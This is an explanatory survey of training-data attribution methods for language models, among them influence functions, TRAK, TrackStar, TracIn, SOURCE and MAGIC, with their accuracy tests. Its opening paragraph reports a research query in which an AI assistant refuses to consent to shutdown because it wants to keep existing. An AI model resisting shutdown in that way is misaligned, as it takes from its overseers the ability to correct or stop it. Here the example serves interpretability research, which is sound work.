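The most striking difference was between small and large models. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down because it wanted to "continue existing and learning". For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages included one about Israeli coalition politics that contained the words "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal faces separation from its crew, and a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert. The pattern was similar for a word problem about selling hair clips, where the smallest model's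 top passages included several that merely repeated words such as "add", and a legal text about clips in a lift accident. The largest model's top two passages worked through other mathematical problems.

This comparison depends partly on the researchers' reading of selected passages. They also set aside passages whose influence was concentrated on a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether these passages were errors or real influences. A test with translated queries is less open to interpretation. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for two queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish versions of those queries. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size.

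Influence was also unevenly distributed. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. But no single passage dominated. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would make the whole response about 2.7 times as likely. For eight queries to the largest model, no passage scored that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. For famous quotations, however, the top passages were near-exact copies of the quoted text.

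Word order mattered more than the researchers had expected. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how various sentences influenced a model's ability to complete it. Paraphrases had a strong influence if Pfaff's name came last. If the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence then made almost no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same effect. One set of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query, but only 0.030 when the order was reversed.

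Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network processes earlier words in its lower layers and forms its detailed predictions in its upper layers. A sentence that begins with the name therefore updates different weights from one that ends with it. But the scores measure only the effects of small changes around the finished model, so the method would miss any ability to reverse a fact that a model might learn through larger changes during training.

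Another limitation is that the researchers computed influence scores for four pretrained models, while many of the responses came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. At best, the scores show how the assistant became able to give a response, but not why fine-tuning made that response more likely.

### Storing gradients instead of recomputing them

With EK-FAC, each new batch of queries requires another pass over the training data. Saving the training gradients would avoid this, but a single gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes. Researchers can shrink each gradient to a few thousand numbers by multiplying it by a projection matrix, though the matrix itself would take up 128 terabytes.

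*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra, which avoids this problem by using the same structure as EK-FAC. Because each layer's gradient is a sum of products of inputs and output gradients, LoGra can compress the inputs and output gradients before multiplying them. It never forms the full gradient, and its projection matrices take up about one gigabyte. Once the compressed gradients are on disk, LoGra can find influential examples by searching them. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a dataset of a billion tokens, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC and needed a fifth of the memory.

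Compression discards information, but Choe and colleagues argue that damping already does something similar. They show that damping multiplies each eigenvector's contribution by *c*/(*c* + λ), where *c* is the curvature in that direction. A direction whose curvature is ten times λ keeps 91% of its contribution, while one whose curvature is a tenth of λ keeps only 9%. Projecting onto the high-curvature directions has a similar effect, except that it removes the other directions entirely. This is a reason to expect the scores to stay accurate after compression, but it doesn't show how many directions are enough.

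In practice, using more directions gives better scores, but storage limits how many can be used. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that loading gradients from disk could take up 96% of LoGra's query time. Their method, *LoRIF*, stores each layer's compressed gradient as the product of two thin matrices, usually just a column and a row. A 100-by-100 gradient then takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000. LoRIF also keeps only the most important directions of the Hessian. Both steps lose some accuracy, but the space they save allows a much larger projection, which adds more accuracy than they lose.

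Li, Le and colleagues tested LoRIF on the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus. They could not feasibly retrain a model that large, so they gave it one further training step on the examples that each method ranked highest for a query, and measured how much more likely the model's answer became. LoRIF's examples raised the probability by roughly 1.5 times as much as LoGra's, while LoRIF used less than a fifth of the storage and about a fifth of the query time. This is evidence that the examples were useful for producing the answer, but not that the model had originally learned the answer from them.

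The 70-billion-parameter test covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and none of the pretraining data. LoRIF still has to compute every training gradient once, which for a full pretraining corpus could take about as much compute as the training did. EK-FAC was more accurate than LoRIF in a test on a small GPT-2 model, but it took 20 hours to score a batch of queries that the most accurate version of LoRIF scored in under five minutes.

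### Doing without the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Instead of calculating how the parameters would move, they try out many slightly different versions of the trained model and observe which losses rise and fall together. If the versions that do badly on a training example also tend to do badly on the query, the example probably helps with the query. The estimated effect of removing *z* is the covariance of the two losses:

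$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta}\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big)$$

The program generates the versions by starting from the trained parameters and taking small training steps with random noise added. A penalty like the one in damping keeps the parameters near their trained values. After each step, the program records the loss on every training example and query of interest. It then computes the covariance from these losses, without computing or inverting a Hessian.

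For well-behaved models, Kreer and colleagues prove that the result is approximately the ordinary influence function. In the example of the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, if we let θ vary randomly around 4 as the theory requires, without the penalty, its covariance with the loss on the 10 is −1.5, so the estimate for the fit without the 10 is again 2.5. Unlike the ordinary formula, the covariance still exists when the Hessian is singular. The method works for any kind of layer, including the attention layers that Grosse and colleagues left out, and it can score every pair of tokens at once. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three".

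Whether this method needs less compute than EK-FAC depends on the job. Each version of the model has to process every training example being searched, so the compute required grows with the size of the search. In a test with 400 training passages and 18 queries, the method was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC on the largest models. But such a small search is the worst case for EK-FAC, which does most of its computation before the first query. On small image classifiers, EK-FAC was about five times as fast as this method.

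Kreer and colleagues measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares a method's predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The Bayesian method matched EK-FAC on image classifiers but did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters. They attribute the worse result to the difficulty of sampling versions of a language model properly. Nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose the strengths of the noise and the penalty, which determine which versions count as nearby.

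## How do TRAK and methods that follow the training run work?

An influence function starts from one finished model and estimates what retraining would have changed. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did the retraining. They trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of one dataset, then looked for a simple rule that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. This takes far too much compute for a large language model, but methods that need less compute can imitate it. The 2022 work also led to the usual test of whether those methods succeed.

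### Datamodels

A datamodel explains the output for one query, such as a photo of a cat. Ilyas and colleagues drew a random half of the training set, trained a classifier on it, and recorded how far the classifier's score for "cat" exceeded its highest score for any other class. After many repetitions, they fitted a linear regression that predicts this output from the subset *S′* that the classifier trained on:

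$$g(S')=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\beta_i$$

The weight β*ᵢ* is the average amount that example *i* adds to the output when it is present. A prediction probably depends on only a few examples, so the fit also penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images, researchers trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds to train, for a total of about two months on a single graphics processor. They reused the same classifiers for every query. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation of over 0.99 with the actual outputs, even though each prediction was a simple sum of weights for the training images included. The weights also showed which images a prediction relied on. For half of the test photos, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen by weight made new classifiers get the photo wrong.

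Datamodels can give weight to duplicate documents even when their leave-one-out effect is zero. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter (an output of 1) if it trained on the encyclopedia entry or the worksheet, and fails (an output of 0) if it trained on neither. Deleting just one of them from the full dataset changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But among models trained on random halves of the dataset, those with the encyclopedia entry always succeed, and those without it succeed only half the time. The same is true of the worksheet, so the regression gives each document a weight of 0.5. The fit is imperfect, since it predicts 0.25 for a model with neither document and 1.25 for a model with both. If a hundred pages gave the figure, almost every random half would include some of them, so each page's weight would again be close to zero.

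### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a test for any method that scores training examples. The test adds up the scores of the examples in a training subset to predict the output of a model trained on that subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs across many subsets.

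For example, suppose that a method gives four training examples, A, B, C and D, scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1. We train a model on each of four subsets and compare:

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.7 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.2 |

The method puts the middle two subsets in the wrong order. If *d* is the difference between a subset's two ranks and *m* is the number of subsets, the rank correlation is

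$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guesses average 0. The LDS for a whole test is the average over many queries. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each, and averaged their outputs, because models trained on the same data can behave differently.

The LDS doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If we multiplied all the scores above by a thousand, the LDS would still be 0.8. It also tests sums over many examples, so a method could have a fairly high LDS and still rank the wrong document first.

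### TRAK, step by step

Datamodels do very well on this test because fitting them amounts to optimising for it, but they can require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. TRAK, which stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, is designed to reach similar accuracy with far fewer models. It does this mainly by replacing the network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had an accurate leave-one-out formula.

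1. TRAK measures the model's output as log-odds. If *p* is the probability of the correct answer, the log-odds are *f* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.99. The training loss, −log *p*, then equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss used in logistic regression. A choice among thousands of possible tokens becomes a yes-or-no question about the correct one.
2. It treats *f* as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. The network then becomes a logistic regression in which the input for each example is the gradient of *f*, instead of the example's text or pixels.
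3. It compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers with a random projection matrix. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that this is very likely to leave the dot products between gradients almost unchanged, and the regression depends only on those dot products.
4. It applies the leave-one-out formula to the compressed gradients.
5. It averages the results over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data. This reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs. Using subsets also helps with duplicates, as it did for the moon's diameter.
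6. It moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, on the assumption that most examples have no real effect on a given output.

Before the last step, the score of training example *zᵢ* for a query *q* is

$$\tau_i(q)=\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_{m,i})\right]\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m(q)^{\top}(\Phi_m^{\top}\Phi_m)^{-1}\phi_m(z_i)\right]$$

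Here *M* is the number of models, φ*ₘ* is a compressed gradient from model *m*, and the rows of the matrix Φ*ₘ* are the compressed gradients of the training examples. *p*ₘ,ᵢ is the probability that model *m* gives to the correct answer for *zᵢ*. The inverse matrix plays the same role as the inverse Hessian in an influence function. With one model, the formula is an influence function that uses the Gauss–Newton Hessian and compressed gradients.

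In tests on image and text classifiers, TRAK roughly matched the LDS of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. TRAK can use several checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) from the same training run, which reduces the number of runs needed. On CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.355 with 100 separately trained models and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five runs. But even five runs are too many for a developer whose largest model takes months to train.

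Another problem is the factor 1 − *p* in the formula. A model that has learned a fact well predicts it with high probability, so the factor shrinks the scores of the documents that state it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. For a fact taught by *N* documents, they measured what share of those documents appeared in a method's top *N*. In one of their two tasks, TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one, but less than 10% when each had fifty.

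They found that the useful evidence was usually in a handful of tokens, and that averaging over the whole document hid it in noise. They therefore computed log-odds gradients for each token without the factor 1 − *p*, then averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with fifty documents per fact, this raised the share found by a simple comparison of gradients from 1% to 100%. The facts were short and had one-token answers, which probably made the important tokens easier to isolate than they would be for a style or a habit.

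### TrackStar

Searching a full pretraining corpus is also difficult because a few bad candidates among millions can fill the top of the list. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran TRAK on a fact-tracing test like the one by Akyürek and colleagues. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 40 out of 100 with 300 distracting sentences per fact, but fell to 0.1 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences. They attributed most of the failure to their version of TRAK weighting log-odds gradients by document instead of by token, and not adjusting for the gradients' overall size.

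Their own method, TrackStar, uses one model and the ordinary loss. It scores a training passage by the cosine of the angle between its corrected gradient and the query's. The corrected gradient is

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The vector *V* holds the average squared gradient for each parameter, which the training program had already estimated. Dividing by the square root of *V* stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating the comparison. *P* is a random projection that compresses the result to 65,536 numbers.

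*R* is an approximate Hessian, which reduces the weight of directions that many gradients share. Chang and colleagues calculated it from a mixture of training gradients and query gradients. All their queries used templates such as "is located in the following country". Without the query gradients, the search tended to return passages that resembled the template but were unrelated to the fact being queried.

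Using the cosine instead of the dot product removes the effect of a gradient's magnitude. Long passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise appear in the results for almost every query. This correction mattered most. In searches of the full corpus with *V* but without *R*, switching from dot products to cosines raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.3 to 25. Adding *R* raised it to 34.

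Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a public collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then stored a compressed gradient for every passage, and these gradients took up 87 terabytes. They searched everything the model had trained on for 5,415 factual queries, whereas Grosse and colleagues had scanned only a fraction of their corpus.

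### Influential documents that don't state the fact

At least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact in 51.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for BM25. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

BM25's occasional wrong picks don't fully explain this result. In a smaller search limited to Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences that a dataset listed as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, while the ones TrackStar picked raised it by 0.90.

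Many of the influential passages made the answer more likely indirectly. When a query asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For other queries, the passages only mentioned the answer or a person with a similar name. Some passages were noise, such as a page about a gaming podcast that was the top result for the city where Cadillac was founded. The influential passages stated the fact more often as models became larger and trained for longer, but not always.

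As in the test of LoRIF, one extra training step doesn't show what originally taught the model the answer. Park and colleagues had already run a more direct test on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on Wikipedia abstracts, picked 50 facts it knew, and retrained it without certain abstracts. Removing the abstracts with the highest TRAK scores reduced its accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for those that BM25 ranked highest and 12% for those labelled as stating the facts.

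They suggest that the model might combine several facts, as in the example of Obama's birthplace, or copy a sentence pattern. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it learn what to call a person from Korea. Errors in the labels and the model's earlier pretraining may also have contributed.

Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar retrieved fewer supporting passages for the most common facts. This may be because the model learned these facts early, leaving only small gradients in the final model, which TrackStar uses.

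### TracIn

TracIn, the gradient method that did worse than BM25 in Akyürek and colleagues' first test, avoids this problem by looking at earlier stages of training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal version of the method. Each time the training program uses an example, this version measures the loss on the query before and after, and credits the example with the reduction. If each training step uses one example, the credits of all the examples add up to exactly the total fall in the query's loss.

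This would require knowing the query before training began. But for a small step, the reduction is approximately the learning rate multiplied by the dot product of the two gradients, which one can compute afterwards from saved parameters. TracIn adds up this product over a set of checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{c}\eta_c\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{c})^{\top}\nabla L(q,\theta^{c})$$

Here θᶜ stands for the parameters at checkpoint *c* and η*c* for the learning rate. Computing this doesn't require inverting a Hessian. However, Barez and colleagues warn that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. In a test on a small digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training approximated the sum over every step better than the last checkpoint did.

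TracIn gives credit to duplicates. The encyclopedia entry and the worksheet would both have gradients that match the moon query early in training, so both would get positive scores. But TracIn doesn't account for what happens after each step. Suppose that in the earlier model, with one parameter θ and a loss of ½(*x* − θ)², θ starts at 0, the learning rate is ½, and we train on 10 and then on 2. The first step moves θ to 5 and the second moves it back to 3.5. For the query 4, the loss falls from 8 to 0.5 and then to 0.125, so the ideal version of TracIn credits the 10 with a reduction of 7.5. But without the 10, the step on the 2 would move θ from 0 to 1, where the loss is 4.5, so the 10 reduced the final loss by only 4.375.

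### SOURCE

To estimate the effect of removing an example, one has to follow its contribution through the rest of the run. In the example above, the step on the 10 moved θ by 5, and the step on the 2 then halved that shift, leaving 2.5. In general, each later step multiplies a small shift in the parameters by *I* − η*H*, where *H* is the Hessian of the loss on that step's data. If the program uses one example per step, removing *z* from step *k* of a run with *T* steps changes the final parameters by about

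$$\eta_k\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{k})$$

Researchers call this unrolling. Computing it directly requires the parameters from every training step, and by 2024 the largest model anyone had done this for had only 300,000 parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced an approximation called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay the same throughout each one. SOURCE needs only a handful of checkpoints to estimate these averages, and it uses EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian.

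Within a segment, the long product becomes an exponential. If the segment has *K* steps and a learning rate of η, a shift that existed at its start is multiplied by e^(−η*K*σ) in a direction with curvature σ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, almost none of the shift remains where the curvature is 1, but about 90% remains where it is 0.01. Later training therefore erases an example's effect mainly in directions with high curvature.

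This lets SOURCE handle pretraining followed by fine-tuning. It can estimate what a document contributed during pretraining and how much of that contribution remained after fine-tuning. An ordinary influence function cannot separate the two stages.

With only one segment, SOURCE is approximately a damped influence function with λ = 1/(η*K*). This gives a reason for damping besides making the Hessian invertible. Damping also accounts for how little a finite training run moves the parameters in nearly flat directions. The formula also gives a value for λ, which researchers otherwise have to choose by hand.

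SOURCE with *C* checkpoints takes *C* times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in their experiments, on models with up to 120 million parameters.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the effect of a small change in an example's weight exactly, without assuming that anything stays constant within a segment. Their method treats the whole training run as one long calculation that turns the weights of the examples into a loss on the query. It then differentiates that calculation:

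1. Fix everything random, including the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that repeating the run would give the same model.
2. Train the model, saving its state at some of the steps.
3. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
4. Go back through the run one step at a time. At each step, calculate how the loss would change if each example in that batch had slightly more weight, then convert the gradient into one for the previous state.
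5. Add up each example's contributions from all the steps that used it.

Saving every state of the training run would take too much space. An algorithm called REPLAY saves only a few and recomputes the others as needed, so the number of saved states grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training did.

Most methods predict how a model would behave on average if it were retrained on different data. But some differences between models are due to chance, and no attribution to data can explain those. MAGIC holds the randomness in training fixed and predicts what a particular run would have produced with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on instruction data, then repeated the run without a random 1% of the examples. MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97. The score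 fell as they removed more data, because MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the original run.

The exact derivative therefore doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. In the moon example, MAGIC would correctly calculate that the encyclopedia entry and the worksheet each have a tiny effect.

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the weights must change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training set-ups don't meet this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

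In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, whose developers had filtered hazardous knowledge out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and scored each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. When they retrained the model without the 10% of tokens that scored highest, its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. They combined all the test questions into one query, so they had to go back through the training run only once.

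### Sharing replays between queries

A thousand separate queries would require a thousand replays, or passes back through the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by combining queries. One replay can compute the influence of every training example on any weighted mixture of queries, such as twice the loss on one question minus the loss on another. If many queries depend on similar training data, a few well-chosen mixtures should provide most of the information that separate replays would.

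After each replay, the program makes one forward pass through the run to calculate how much each query's influences overlap with those of the mixture. It then estimates each query's scores as the best combination of the scores of the mixtures measured so far. Chen and colleagues give two ways of choosing the mixtures. MAGE is designed to minimize the total error in the recovered table of influence scores. SPELL gives every query equal importance.

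With 100 replays for 500 CIFAR-10 photos, MAGE recovered the table with a relative error of only 16%, but its LDS was 0.34, because a few photos with very large influences dominated the total error. SPELL's LDS was 0.45. On a 92-million-parameter language model, also with 100 replays for 500 queries, SPELL had an LDS of 0.55, compared with 0.995 for a full set of 500 replays. Sharing replays saves most of the computation but loses much of the accuracy that was MAGIC's main advantage.

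### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Computation for a new query | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Many models trained on random subsets | Run every model on the query, then fit a regression | The trained models |
| TRAK | Several models trained on subsets, or checkpoints from a few runs | One gradient per model, then a search | A few thousand numbers per example, for each model |
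| TrackStar | Final model | One gradient, then a search | 65,536 numbers per passage |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and the learning rates | Gradients of the query and the training data at each checkpoint | Checkpoints, and compressed gradients if one wants to reuse them |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints, the learning rates and the number of steps | About *C* times an EK-FAC query, for *C* checkpoints | Checkpoints and their approximate Hessians |
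| MAGIC | Control of the run, with all randomness fixed | Three to five times the computation of training | A few saved training states |
| MAGE and SPELL | The same as MAGIC | A share of a fixed number of replays and forward passes | As for MAGIC, plus one number per training example for each replay |

All of these methods also need the training data. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen have released the final parameters but not the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can use SOURCE and MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning runs, as Quirke and colleagues point out.

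## How reliable is attribution at scale?

An attribution method returns a ranked list of training documents whether or not the ranking is right. Researchers have three main ways to check the ranking. They can retrain the model without some of the data and see whether its outputs change as the attribution scores predicted. They can teach a model facts whose sources they know and see whether the method finds those sources. They can also compare the rankings from different training runs and different methods.

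In an early study, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the accuracy of influence estimates varied widely with the network, the test image and the training settings. They removed single images from the training data of image classifiers, trained a little further, and compared the changes in loss with the influence estimates. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. In LeNet, a small network, it was 0.83 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.28 for an image with a typical loss. For a tiny flower classifier, it was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and 0.51 without it.

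On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photos, Basu and colleagues tested two query photos and found correlations below 0.15 for both. Retraining was part of the problem. When they trained the original model slightly longer without removing any photos, its loss on one of the two queries fell by 0.68. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of deleting one photo. Basu and colleagues suggested measuring the effect of groups of examples, as the linear datamodeling score (LDS) does.

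### Predicting the outcome of retraining

Quirke and colleagues used the LDS to compare four methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, then retrained it 400 times on different subsets of that text. The table shows how well each method predicted the retrained models' losses on 50 test passages.

| Method | What it uses | LDS | Pairs in the right order |
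|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 | 94% |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.39 | 63% |
| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.26 | 59% |
| TrackStar | Final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 | 56% |

The last column roughly converts the LDS into the chance that a method correctly predicts which of two retrained models will have the higher loss on a passage, assuming predictions and losses follow a joint normal distribution. Guessing would be right half the time, so EK-FAC and TrackStar, the methods researchers have applied to the largest models, do only slightly better than chance.

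Quirke and colleagues measured MAGIC's score under favourable conditions. Fine-tuning is short and starts from a model that already works, and they copied their set-up from the original MAGIC paper. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried the method on pretraining. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and program code. The two-step training problems always required multiplication and then addition. The 200 test problems reversed that order, and the larger model learned to solve all of them.

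Lee and colleagues first used MAGIC to trace this ability through the smaller model's whole training run. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through the run. At 0.45% per step, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁹ over 30,518 steps, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent numbers much above 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the blocks of training text ended up without a finite score.

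Capping the gradient's size kept all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. These figures are similar to TrackStar's 0.18 on GPT-2 but much less certain. Each comes from 12 training subsets, too few to distinguish an LDS of 0.2 from zero, whereas Quirke and colleagues had 400 retrained models.

MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained the larger model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints and attributed only those steps. The LDS was at least 0.86 for all four stretches and at least 0.99 for three of them. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave an LDS near zero on the same tests. But in the smaller model, a 400-step stretch with smaller batches had an LDS of −0.08. Because the length and batch size changed together, the experiment doesn't show which one lowered the score.

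In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why the length of a training run should affect the accuracy of attribution. They studied unrolling, which follows the effect of removing a training example through the later training steps. Each step of the calculation approximates a curve with a straight line, which introduces an error that grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the rest of the run. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation between estimated and actual effects fell from 0.67 at a very low learning rate to 0.28 at a rate twelve times as high.

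Most gradient-based attribution formulas assume that the model was trained with plain gradient descent, in which a parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. But most language models are trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. On AdamW's first step, for example, every parameter moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. If we removed a training example that supplied half of a parameter's gradient, the parameter would still move just as far, but a formula that assumes gradient descent would predict half the movement.

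A version that Deng and colleagues derived for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 for the Llama model at the lowest learning rate, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2. MAGIC already follows the optimiser's actual steps, so a mismatch with the optimiser cannot explain its failure over a full run. That failure could come from errors that accumulate over 30,000 steps or from the cap on the gradient.

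They derived a way to estimate the error in each score from the original run alone, which may help people who cannot afford to retrain. These estimates had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual errors, so a developer could use them to identify which scores to distrust.

### Finding planted facts

A method could be poor at predicting the results of retraining and still be good at finding the documents that taught a model a particular fact. Yu and colleagues tested this with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), a set of facts they invented. In one task, the model learned new functions that always return the same value. In the other, it learned arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues, such as which queue takes stalled vehicles. The researchers could then change one feature of the data at a time.

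In the function task, as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of a fact's documents that EK-FAC placed at the top of its ranking fell from 70% to 45%, while TRAK's results collapsed. With 50 facts in the dataset, a random ranking would find about 2%, so EK-FAC did far better than chance even with 50 documents per fact, though it missed most of them. The other gradient methods never exceeded 35%. Adding documents that copied the format of the test questions but described irrelevant functions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero, even when each fact had only one document. In the sorting task, no gradient method exceeded 32%.

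A fall in the scores can be correct, since leaving out any one of fifty documents that teach the same fact has almost no effect. But by using log-odds gradients and only the highest-scoring tokens, Yu and colleagues showed that the gradients did contain the evidence. For one query about a sorting rule, the standard calculation scored the names of objects highest in a correct document and ranked that document 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

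The repair increased the share of documents found, averaged across the tests, by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for a simple comparison of gradients. The gains for the other modified methods fell between these. The repair was also checked by retraining, using the dataset from Akyürek and colleagues' fact-tracing test. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the retrained model's accuracy by 40% when TRAK used log-odds gradients, compared with 8% when it did not. For EK-FAC, the full repair increased the reduction from 30% to 46%.

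On that dataset, restricting the score to the top tokens made little difference. The best number of tokens also varied between the two invented tasks, and someone tracing an ordinary model has no known answers to help choose that number.

### Finding patterns learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning on invented facts gives clear answers, but pretraining mixes every fact with a great deal of related text. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test for that case, using models of the GPT-2 type and up to 5.6 billion tokens of text:

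1. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and separated the training sentences that contained it from the rest.
2. They trained one model on all the sentences and another without the ones they had separated.
3. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which suggests that the missing sentences had taught the model the answer.
4. They ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern or fact.

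To isolate the property being tested, the researchers used pairs of test sentences that differed only in that property. For example, they subtracted a training sentence's influence on the ungrammatical "There are all cars" from its influence on "There are few cars".

Up to 86% of the best influence method's top ten sentences contained this pattern. The best figure was 51% for certain question structures and for words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", it was only 30%. BM25, a keyword search, scored 100% on these pronouns, probably because the two test sentences differed in one pronoun, so matching that word was enough.

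For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and for a model trained on Wikipedia the figure was 26%. This is far above chance, since only a tiny fraction of the sample mentioned any given pair, but most of the top sentences did not state the fact. In the Wikipedia model, with a method closely related to EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some used the right relation with the wrong names, such as "capital of" in a sentence about Germany. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short sentence.

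Some of these sentences may have helped. Filtering had also removed many of the sentences that mentioned only one of the names, but only those that mentioned both counted as correct. A model may learn that Paris is a likely answer to questions about capitals from sentences that never mention France. Similarly, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself".

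Facts were also difficult to isolate. Among facts with enough support in the corpus, removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy by only three to four percentage points. The Wikipedia model had 3,221 such facts, but only 261 met the test's condition that the full model got them right and the filtered model got them wrong. The test therefore provides little evidence about facts that a model can infer in several ways.

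### Finding harmful examples

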